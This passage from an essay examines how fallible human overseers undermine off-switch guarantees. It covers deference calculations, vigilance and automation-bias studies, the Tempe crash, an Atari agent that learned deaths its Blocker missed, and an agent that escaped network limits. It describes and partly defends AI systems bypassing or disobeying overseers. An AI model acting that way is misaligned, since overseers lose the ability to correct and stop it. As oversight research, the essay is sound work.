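The overseer who approves everything is an odd case. The robot gets exactly the same result whether it asks or not, so it has no reason to disable a switch that nobody uses. By the standard of the off-switch game there is nothing wrong with this robot, since waiting is never worse than acting. But every harmful action goes through. (If the action looked bad on average, the robot would switch itself off sooner than propose it to such a person.)

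The robot's deference is poor evidence that the oversight works. False alarms give the robot a reason to bypass the overseer, while misses let harm through. Dividing the condition by f shows that, for a given action, deference depends only on the ratio h/f, which has to exceed 9.9 in this example. The robot therefore defers to an overseer with a hit rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, who lets 99% of the harm through. It bypasses one who catches 99% of harmful actions but also stops 20% of good ones, even though that overseer would prevent far more harm.

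Sixteen years before the off-switch game, the human-factors researchers Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed a similar calculation for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures, in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*. It uses the misses and false alarms of each, the harms of wrong decisions and benefits of right ones, and the prior probability of a failure. Their rule is for people who design or evaluate systems, whereas in the off-switch game the robot itself makes the calculation about its own supervisor.

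### Mistakes that don't shrink with the stakes

The β model is mathematically convenient, but it assumes that people hardly ever make serious mistakes. Since the chance of an error depends only on U, it falls exponentially as the harm grows. Here is how a human with β = 1 compares with one who misses 30% of harmful actions of any size:

| Loss if the action goes ahead | Chance of approval, β = 1 | Expected loss, β = 1 | Expected loss, 30% missed |
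|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.14 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.0005 | 3 |
| 100 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 30 |

In the β model, the expected loss from a harmful proposal peaks at about 0.28β, when the action's loss is about 1.3β. Beyond that point, the expected loss falls as the action gets worse, because the human is more likely to stop it. Proposing a catastrophe therefore carries almost no expected loss in this model, since the human is almost certain to stop it.

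This would be reasonable if people always knew what was at stake, since most people take more care over a decision they know is important. But Grigorev approved the most consequential command of his evening because he thought it would delete something else. This can't happen in the game, because the human knows U and errs only in acting on it.

Later models of human error often keep the same feature. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a robot that learns what a human values from preferences the human sends it, such as which of two risotto recipes tastes better. They assume the human is "bounded rational", which they consider more realistic. In one version, random noise affects each comparison, so errors are common when two options are nearly equal and rare when they are far apart. In another, the human can't distinguish options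 whose values differ by less than a fixed amount, but judges larger differences well.

Vigilance decrement and complacency depend on factors other than how close the decision is. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may increase the problems with its human operator, and noted that the classic approach leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator may become more likely to make errors in those conditions as failures become rarer, even if each failure is just as serious.

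That matters for deference because the off-switch game demands a better overseer as harm becomes rarer. With G = 1, L = 10 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the hit rate has to exceed the following:

| Share of proposals that are harmful | Hit rate needed for deference |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 2% | 24.5% |
| 1% | 49.5% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | No hit rate is high enough |

Improving the robot thus makes it harder for the overseer to earn its deference, while vigilance decrement and complacency may be lowering the overseer's hit rate. If 0.1% of the robot's actions are harmful, even a person who caught every one would need a false-alarm rate below about 1% for the robot to defer. This standard is reasonable because there is little harm left to catch and each false alarm still loses the benefit of a useful action.

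Two things could offset this. If the rarer failures are also worse, the condition is easier to meet. With L = 100, for example, the threshold at 0.1% returns to about 50%. People who rarely see a harmful proposal may also stop fewer good ones, which lowers f. But if they do this by checking less, they become similar to the overseer who approves everything, and the robot has no reason to consult or bypass that overseer.

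### What a question costs

In the original game, asking is free. In practice the human has to read the proposal and think about it, and the robot has to wait. If each question costs c, the robot defers only when

(1 − p)hL > pfG + c.

In the example with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, the gain from asking was 0.0405, so the robot would stop asking if each question reduced its payoff by more than about 4% of the value of a good action. If the overseer approves everything, the robot is indifferent when asking has no downside, but any reduction in payoff makes it act alone. The robot may stop deferring even to an overseer who is always right. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and loses 10, that overseer's answers are worth only 0.01 per question, and the robot would act alone if asking reduced its payoff by more than that.

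Benavoli and colleagues prove that if communication carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty about the human's preferences never defers, even to a rational human. They advise people who value the off switch not to penalise the robot for asking. But designers may not be able to avoid this penalty in practice, since asking takes up the overseer's limited time whether or not the robot's goals account for it. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, describes an agent that learns to ask when the risk is high and to act alone when it is safe, to spare the human unnecessary work.

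The burden of asking questions also limits an obvious remedy for human error. People judge a short, simple step more reliably than a long plan with many branches, so a robot could break its plan into small steps and ask about each one, but this multiplies the number of questions. A household robot that asked before it picked up every plate would be safe but useless, and its owner would probably soon be saying yes without looking.

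Another simplification is that the game ends after one decision. Suppose it lasts 50 rounds, and the robot has two possible actions, worth −2 and 3 in each round, but doesn't know which is which. It proposes the bad one, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that the action was bad, but shutting down would lose it the chance to try the other action, so it prefers to sit idle for a round and then propose that one. This is much less dangerous than carrying on with the bad action, but it is still disobedience. A third answer, "wait", would let the human refuse an action without ending the game, and an order to shut down would then mean that nothing else was worth trying either. This works only if the human also chooses correctly between "wait" and "shut down".

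### When the robot has the wrong model

So far the robot has been right about the odds. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, looked at what happens when a programmer's mistake makes it wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns what a human values from the human's behaviour.)

In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. The robot's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes the robot expect 54 when the true value is −50. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The action is worth −50 in half of these cases, or 5% of all cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human loses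 on average however well they choose their orders.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. The faulty robot treats carrying on as good in every possible case, so no order could change its decision. In the inequality, this means p is 1 and the left-hand side is zero. Any chance of a false alarm is then enough to make the robot act alone, even if the human is an excellent judge.

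Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down when told. The human can now order the safe action first and a shutdown second. A sound robot earns 1 by following the first order, while a faulty one ignores it but has to obey the second and earns 0, so the average is 0.9. This protection disappears if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey concludes that unless designers can rule out all such errors, the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". That seems right, because people want an off switch largely in case the rest of the design is faulty, and this switch works only if the rest of the design is sound.

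*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and can use past orders to work out what the human values. The paper calls a robot blindly obedient if it always follows the latest order. Theorem 3 proves that the best possible robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is rational. When the human is fallible, a robot that correctly infers the human's preferences does better by sometimes disobeying. The worse the human's judgement, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, but the robot also learns more slowly because the orders are noisier evidence.

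This assumes the robot has the right model of what people might want. If the model leaves something out, the robot is less obedient than it should be and can do worse than one that simply follows orders. For example, a cleaning robot whose model doesn't include noise can't explain an order to stop vacuuming at night, so it treats the order as a human mistake. Including too many considerations is safer, since in Milli and colleagues' simulations this made the robot more obedient, and it still eventually did better than a robot that simply follows orders.

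Milli and colleagues also found a way to make the robot less sensitive to its estimate of the overseer. The theoretically best robot behaves differently depending on the value of β it assigns to the human. A simpler one, which acts on whichever preferences make the human's past orders most likely, behaves the same whatever value it assumes. It is also at least as likely as any other robot of this kind to follow the first order it receives. As a further safeguard, the robot can obey a fixed number of orders at the start and check how often its model accounts for them. If the model does badly, the robot keeps obeying. They recommend designs that "err on the side of obedience" for now, but acknowledge that people are not truly noisily rational, and their result about β holds only for people who are.

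With more than one robot, the effect of a worse overseer is harder to predict. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the game to two robots that share a fallible supervisor. When the robots are unsure whether their interests conflict, under some conditions a robot becomes more inclined to seek supervision as the human's judgement gets worse.

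### Overriding a poor judge

One reply is that a robot is right to bypass a bad overseer. The overseer with a 30% hit rate in the earlier example lowers the average value of an action from 0.89 to about 0.87, so the robot serves people better by not asking. Few parents would want the toddler's car to stop on a motorway because the toddler pressed the button. Milli and colleagues add that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

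Human-factors researchers have made the same case about adults. A common principle in their field is that the human must have final authority over the automation. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, reply that this depends on the context, and use probability theory to defend letting machines take authority from people in some situations. For example, Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a 1995 air crash near Cali, Colombia, in which the pilots responded immediately to a warning that they were about to hit the ground but forgot to retract the speed brake they had extended earlier. Inagaki argues that a mechanism that retracted the brake automatically at maximum thrust could have prevented the crash.

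This is a good argument for the speed brake. It is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and the brake at once, so the pilot's intention is nearly certain. Engineers can also work out the rule in advance, test it and limit it to one lever. A robot in the off-switch game has much wider discretion. For any action, it decides from its own estimates whether to consult the human, who may learn of the action only afterwards.

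Those estimates have to be very accurate. If the overseer has the same 90% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate as before, and 99% of the robot's actions are good, the robot should defer. But if it overestimates that share by half a percentage point, at 99.5%, the harm it expects the overseer to avert falls from 0.09 to 0.045. That is less than the 0.04975 it expects to lose to false alarms, so it acts alone. It would also act alone if it had the share right but overestimated the false-alarm rate as 10%.

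Neth uses this point to object to the whole approach. Part of the appeal of the off-switch game was that designers wouldn't have to specify human values correctly, because the robot would defer and people could correct it. If the human is fallible, deference depends on the robot's prior beliefs about those values, which are presumably just as hard to specify. Russell imagines a plan that would stop climate change but turn the sky permanently orange. A robot would go ahead without asking if it were confident enough in the plan and doubtful enough that asking would reveal people's true preferences. *The Veto Variable* highlights a further condition, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged themselves. If the robot can learn what people want from another source, it may prefer to disable the switch, find out, and then decide.

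Designers could try to restore deference by making the robot believe that the overseer never errs. Neth doubts that this is feasible, and thinks a robot that rules out misleading answers from people would be bad at many real tasks. It would also treat every mistake as what the overseer wanted. When Grigorev approved the command that deleted his database, such a robot would have concluded that he wanted it deleted.

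It is uncertain how far this applies to current AI systems. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer architecture, which today's language models use, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. A coding agent that stops when told probably hasn't first estimated how often its user is right. The danger would arise in a system that kept such estimates and acted on them, and it would be greatest where the overseer had a record of stopping good actions and allowing bad ones.

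## Watching for rare failures and stopping them in time

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes an action to the human and waits for a response. In many real systems, the machine instead carries on by default, and a person has to watch it and interrupt when something goes wrong. A lapse of attention then has the same effect as approving a harmful action. The overseer also has to interrupt before the damage is done, so even one who judges correctly can fail by acting too late.

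### Two hours with a clock

Norman Mackworth began the systematic study of this job during the Second World War, when radar and sonar operators tended to miss rare signals near the end of a watch. In the experiment described in his paper *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), participants spent two hours watching a single hand on a blank clock face. The hand jumped forward about once a second. Twelve times in each half-hour, or about once in 150 jumps, it made a double jump, and the participant had to press a key. The double jumps came at irregular intervals.

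Participants caught about 84% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 74% in the second, 73% in the third and 72% in the fourth. Most of this decline, known as the vigilance decrement, came early. Later studies often found a significant decline within 15 minutes.

A falling hit rate can mean that people have become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or that they now want stronger evidence before they respond. In most vigilance studies, false alarms fall along with hits, which points to the second explanation.

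In the off-switch game, a tired overseer's growing reluctance to respond can therefore increase the robot's incentive to defer, even as more harm gets through. Suppose the overseer's hit rate falls from 84% to 72%, but their ability to tell good actions from bad hasn't changed. If the false-alarm rate was 5%, the standard signal-detection model puts the new rate at about 2%. In the earlier example with 1% harmful actions, the robot's incentive to defer then rises from 0.0345 to 0.0523, although the overseer now lets 28% of the harm through instead of 16%.

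Psychologists disagree about why the decrement happens. The older view is underload, meaning that monitoring demands so little that arousal falls and the mind wanders. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argued instead that sustained attention uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. People who do these tasks rate them as demanding and report stress, and measured blood flow in the brain declines along with performance.

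Experiments that vary the task also count against boredom as the only reason people get worse at detecting signals. Parasuraman and Davies (1977) found that people lose more of this ability when events come quickly and they have to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A faster task should be less boring, so if boredom were the only cause, people should lose less.

The dispute matters for designing an overseer's job. If the problem is underload, the overseer needs more to do, but if it is exhaustion, the overseer needs less to do or shorter shifts. Reading a coding agent's log as it scrolls past looks like the harder kind of task, since the reader has to compare each new command with a remembered plan. If the resource account is right, adding more agents to the screen to keep that person busy would make their monitoring worse.

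### When there is almost nothing to find

People also miss things because they are rare, even in short tasks. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a simplified version of checking luggage, and varied how often an image contained a tool. The last two columns below show their miss rates applied to 10,000 images.

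| Images with a target | Targets missed | Targets in 10,000 images | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 5,000 | 350 |
| 10% | 16% | 1,000 | 160 |
| 1% | 30% | 100 | 30 |

People who seldom found anything gave up the search sooner. This supports the earlier worry that a safer agent might make its overseer less careful, but in these figures the agent's improvement outweighs the overseer's loss of care. When targets become fifty times rarer, the number missed still falls by a factor of about twelve. Someone who assumed a constant 7% miss rate would expect 7 misses in the last row instead of 30, and would therefore overestimate how much protection the overseer adds.

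In some of these errors, people may have seen the target but pressed the wrong button. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer and found that they then missed few of the rare targets, which suggests that they had been pressing "nothing there" too quickly and often knew it. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) showed that people still miss some kinds of rare target even when they can correct themselves. An undo button only helps people who realise a moment later what they saw.

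### Laboratory and workplace

Critics have long doubted that the decrement matters much outside the laboratory. Participants in the classic experiments did a dull, unfamiliar task with faint signals and nothing at stake. *In Search of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) argued that researchers largely create the decrement through the conditions they impose. Practice, feedback and rest do reduce it, people rarely miss a bright, obvious signal, and some experiments with pilots and airport screeners found little or no decrement in experts.

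There is better evidence from real work that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added a set of mammograms to the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic, where very few women have cancer. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in the set, compared with about 12% when radiologists read the same cases in a session where half the women had cancer. These were trained specialists doing their normal job, in which missing a cancer is a very serious error.

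Mackworth's 72% therefore can't be taken as the hit rate of a person supervising an AI agent. How far the laboratory results apply probably depends on the task. The overseer's situation is quite similar to that of Mackworth's participants when they watch a long stream of mostly correct actions, the bad one looks much like the rest, and nobody ever reports a miss. There is little similarity if the overseer knows the project well, sets their own pace and gets a loud alarm when something breaks.

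### The test car in Tempe

Both the laboratory research and its critics usually assume that the overseer is at least looking. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

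| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that she is in its path, and holds back any response for one second | Still looking down |
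| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and prepares to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and a rough calculation supports this. Police found that the car could slow at about 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 44 mph in about 70 feet. Full braking a little over a second before impact would therefore have prevented the crash. The woman was in clear view for at least 5.6 seconds before impact, so the operator had more than four seconds to see her, decide and brake, but a single five-second glance away took up nearly all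 of the time she was in view.

The car's automated system disengaged when the operator turned the wheel, as it had when she took over earlier in the trip. It did not resist control, which is what the shutdown problem requires of an agent, but the woman died because the operator did not intervene in time.

Uber's engineers had relied on that intervention, leaving more of the real emergencies to the operator to reduce the software's false alarms. They worried that the software would brake or swerve violently for hazards that weren't there, so they made it wait one second after it calculated that a crash was coming, without alerting the operator. If it could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits after that second, it would only sound an alert and slow gently. They had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever their own system was driving. In simulations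 by Volvo, the manufacturer, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Her training had covered jaywalking pedestrians, and company rules banned phones and required her to keep her hands near the wheel and her foot above the brake. But Uber's supervisors seldom watched the in-car video, usually doing so after someone had reported a problem, and they still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in under a year. A few months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one so it could run more cars.

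One crash can't show how often operators fail, and this operator broke a clear rule. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But it also listed Uber's poor oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, so it treated inattention as something a company should expect and plan for.

The crash also exposes a gap in formal vigilance, under which a human's failure to request shutdown is assessed only by the information they have. For most of those six seconds, the operator was looking at a phone. After dozens of uneventful trips, she might reasonably have expected the next few seconds to go well. If so, she satisfied the condition until she looked up. One could reply that she knew the car was experimental and that she wasn't watching it, which was itself a reason to stop. Either way, the condition doesn't require people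 to gather information, so a theorem that relies on it must also assume that the human looks.

### Watching an agent learn

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, ran an early safety experiment in which a person really did watch everything. Their problem was that an agent learning by trial and error normally has to cause a catastrophe before it learns to avoid one. They put a human between the agent and its environment. The human saw each action before it took effect, and could replace a catastrophic one with a safe one and give the agent a penalty. (Unlike in safe interruptibility, the agent was meant to learn from being interrupted.)

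The agents played three Atari games, for which the researchers chose their own catastrophes:

- In *Pong*, moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen.
- In *Space Invaders*, shooting the player's own defensive barriers.
- In *Road Runner*, losing a life on the first level.

In all three games, the human could prevent the catastrophe by changing the agent's action just beforehand, so the job required no skill at the game. Two of the researchers, Saunders and Sastry, oversaw the agent for 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so they could keep up. The team then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate their decisions, and it took over at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

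The Blocker stopped every catastrophe in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*. In *Road Runner*, it only cut deaths by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The agent scored more by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level, so it still had an incentive to find deaths that the Blocker didn't recognise. An earlier version of the Blocker did well for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

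When that version failed, Saunders and colleagues rechecked the 20,000 frames of human decisions and found mistakes in the labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the Blocker, and the average death rate fell by a factor of 20. So errors made by two motivated researchers, watching a slowed-down game for a few hours, had a large effect on the Blocker trained on their decisions. They could find those errors because they had recordings and because a death in *Road Runner* is easy to see, but people overseeing an agent doing real work may lack recordings, and its failures may be harder to see.

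The paper estimates the human time needed as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person takes over each frame, ρ is the number of frames for every catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. For *Pong*, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to a little over four hours. The overseer faced one catastrophe in 166 frames, close to the one signal in 150 of Mackworth's clock, and for twice as long.

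Once the *Pong* agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. At 0.8 seconds a frame, an overseer working eight-hour shifts would see roughly one attempt every three shifts. Collecting 120 examples from an agent that behaved this well from the start would take 110 days of continuous watching. Saunders and colleagues estimated that *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms to explore, would take a year or more, and they concluded that their method would not scale.

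That estimate still generously assumes that the overseer stays equally quick and accurate however long the watch lasts and however rare catastrophes become. Suppose instead that the overseer misses 30% of catastrophes, as people missed 30% of targets in the visual search experiment when only 1% of images contained one. Collecting 120 correctly labelled catastrophes would then take nearly 160 days, and the Blocker would also learn from about 50 catastrophes labelled as safe.

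Retiring the human early doesn't solve the problem if the agent keeps learning. When the researchers gave the *Pong* agent penalties but stopped blocking its actions, it never completely stopped causing catastrophes, because it forgot how bad they were and had to cause more to relearn it. The machine that replaces the human therefore has to keep blocking actions permanently, and any blind spots it copied from the human will remain.

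Later methods for training robots have kept much of this division of labour. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews systems in which a person takes over when a robot gets into difficulty, and finds that they generally leave the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and make the correction. One of these methods gives the robot a negative reward each time a person starts to intervene, so an operator who reacts late or not at all also makes the training signal less accurate.

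### From noticing to stopping

An overseer can prevent damage only if noticing the problem, deciding what to do, giving the order and having it take effect take less time in total than the system needs to do the damage. Saunders and colleagues could slow the game down until this was true, but they point out that this approach rules out tasks that are fast by nature.

Researchers on automated driving have measured part of this interval, the time a driver needs to take back control after the car's alert. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator under non-emergency conditions. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was about 4.5 seconds when they had only been watching the road and about 6 when they had been reading. People react faster in an emergency, and the Tempe operator took control 3 seconds after an alert earlier in her trip. But designing for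 the average driver is risky, since the slowest took more than five times as long as a typical one.

These times are also measured from a request for help. A car that detects a problem can alert the driver, but the Tempe car sounded its alert only a fifth of a second before impact. An overseer who has to find the problem alone needs additional time to notice it.

Software agents can leave overseers much less time to intervene. If an agent runs one command every five seconds and its overseer takes as long to react as the drivers did, between zero and five more commands will run before the overseer acts. With a hundred such agents, about 500 could run in the slowest case. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list the failures they expect when many agents interact, including oversight that becomes overloaded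 faster than people can intervene.

Interruption suits harm that builds up over time, such as an agent slowly leaking data. The single command that deleted Grigorev's database would have been hard to interrupt in time to help. When an action is quick and irreversible, somebody has to catch it before it runs, as the overseer in the Atari experiments did.

AI companies have recently worked on the last part of the interval, between the order and the stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards from training to release, including a central system that can stop a research job. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. Each time a job requests more output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, according to a Chinese news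 report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A temporary store of earlier permissions causes the delay, which OpenAI wants to eliminate. If the control system breaks down or someone tampers with it, it refuses all requests by default.

This design handles its part of the problem well because it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, and a breakdown stops the work instead of letting it run unsupervised. But the 35 seconds begin when a person or monitoring program gives the order.

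Stopping an AI agent can take hours even after an alert fires. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent in training that found a gap in its network restrictions and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

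| Interval | The clock starts when | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Judging one frame of *Pong* | The frame appears | 0.8 seconds on average |
| Tempe operator's earlier takeover | The car sounds an alert | 3 seconds |
| Drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator | The car asks the driver to take over | About 2 to 26 seconds |
| OpenAI's control system | It receives the order to stop | Up to 35 seconds |
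| OpenAI's September incident | The agent first gets through to the chatbot | About 2 hours 40 minutes |

Thirty-five seconds is less than half a percent of the September total, so an instant halt would have made almost no difference to that incident unless a person or program had given the order sooner. A person knew about the alert within a quarter of an hour. Most of the delay fell between the acknowledgement and the stop, a stage that experiments on vigilance and takeover times barely cover.

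One remedy is to halt the job unless someone intervenes. Under a rule that OpenAI announced in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the job halts unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive. A distracted overseer then causes an unnecessary stop instead of a missed one. The alert in September took 12 minutes, so with the 30-minute wait and 35 seconds for the halt, the agent would have had about 43 minutes online instead of 2 hours 40 minutes. That is far better, but still a long time for a fast agent. The rule also assumes that the automatic stop works, and in September the automatic stop failed.

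OpenAI's monitoring programs can also pause a job themselves, without a person having to notice a problem, 凤凰网 reports. *UniIntervene++* similarly has a trained program decide when to intervene with a robot, though a human can still take over as a last resort. Both reduce the need for people to watch a screen continuously, which they do badly. People still have to step in when the monitor misses something or the automatic stop fails. If the monitor is good, that will happen rarely, so they will have had little practice.

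## Approving what the machine proposes

A system that proposes an action and waits, as in the off-switch game, gives its overseer time to think, and safety then depends on how good the overseer's answer is. The Tempe operator had a few seconds to see a pedestrian and brake, but Grigorev could have taken all evening to think about "terraform destroy".

In the off-switch game, the human's answer depends only on the action's value, U, and not on who proposed it. Real people usually don't know U, so they treat a competent machine's proposal as some evidence that the action is good, and they are often right to do so. Automation bias starts when they rely on the proposal instead of evidence they could easily have checked.

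Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of omission, in which no alert sounds and the person does nothing, from errors of commission, in which the person follows a wrong instruction. Grigorev made both in one night. He missed the swap of the state files, which the agent apparently did not warn him about, and then approved the agent's destructive command.

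Whole organisations can err in the same way. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the UK Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted 736 of the people who ran its branches because of faulty accounting software. Despite substantial evidence that the software was wrong, the Post Office found it easier to believe that hundreds of these people were thieves.

### An aid that is usually right

People might miss the same problems without automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students flew simplified flights on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that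 announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. On average, students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events (2.44 of six), while students without it missed 3% of the same events (0.18 of six). Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions (3.92 of six), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

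In Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the writer took this gap as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. But the students with the aid did better overall, and the published averages show where they gained and lost:

| Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 71.9 | 83.0 | +11.2 |
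| 6 that it failed to announce | 5.8 | 3.6 | −2.3 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 6.0 | 2.1 | −3.9 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 | +5.0 |

(The 6.0 follows from the other figures. Students without the aid had no wrong instruction to follow.)

If every event matters equally, the students were better off with the aid. But they gave 11.2 more correct responses on the events where it worked and 6.2 fewer on the twelve where it failed, so the aid made them worse off if a mistake on one of those twelve does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event. An AI agent's worst proposals could easily matter more than 1.8 times as much as its routine ones.

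The students relied on the aid even though they underrated its accuracy. On average they guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Their errors were more closely related to how they divided the work with the aid. Students who felt that it let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

### Where the attention goes

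A person who follows a wrong instruction may have looked at the contrary evidence and dismissed it, or may never have looked. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer indicates that engine 1 is on fire, but the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The students chose 18 times which engine to shut down, each time with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges.

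Most people went with whichever source was more reliable. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average choice was 0.01. When people could see both sources and were told the odds, they showed no general bias towards the computer. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people don't check the other evidence.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had already shown that people miss more of an automated system's failures when its reliability is constant and they have other tasks to do. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines and sometimes failed to detect a malfunction. The system's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or 56.25% for some volunteers, and switched between those levels every ten minutes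 for others. Volunteers with the constant system caught 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those with the variable one. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Another group, who only had to watch the engines, caught failures efficiently with either system.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) built a general account on results like these in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. When several tasks compete for attention, people shift it away from the task that a machine seems to be handling. If nothing goes wrong, they have no reason to shift it back. On this account, complacency and automation bias largely have the same cause. Parasuraman and Manzey add that people can look at the right information without paying attention to it, since some people in these experiments had looked up the reading that contradicted the machine and followed the machine anyway.

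They also concluded that both experts and novices are susceptible, and that neither practice nor instruction prevents the problem. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that airline pilots in a simulator shut down an engine because of a false fire warning, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Many of the pilots later remembered seeing other signs of a fire that had never appeared. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Expertise helped considerably, but the experts' accuracy still fell by nearly half when the suggestion was wrong.

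The finding on training needs a similar qualification. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) repeated the flight task with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, and varied what they were told. Neither telling people that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each one on the screen made a difference. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced one kind but had no effect on omissions. Students who heard the explanation still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

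Pairs of students did no better than individuals. Across the whole experiment, students missed 31% of the unannounced events and followed 54% of the wrong instructions. If two people failed independently, both would miss only about 10% of the unannounced events and both would follow about 29% of the wrong instructions. The second member of each pair may have been an unusually weak check, because the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work through and had to speak up about any problem, since only the pilot could press the buttons. But a colleague who signs off on an agent's work between other jobs is in much the same position.

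### Permission prompts

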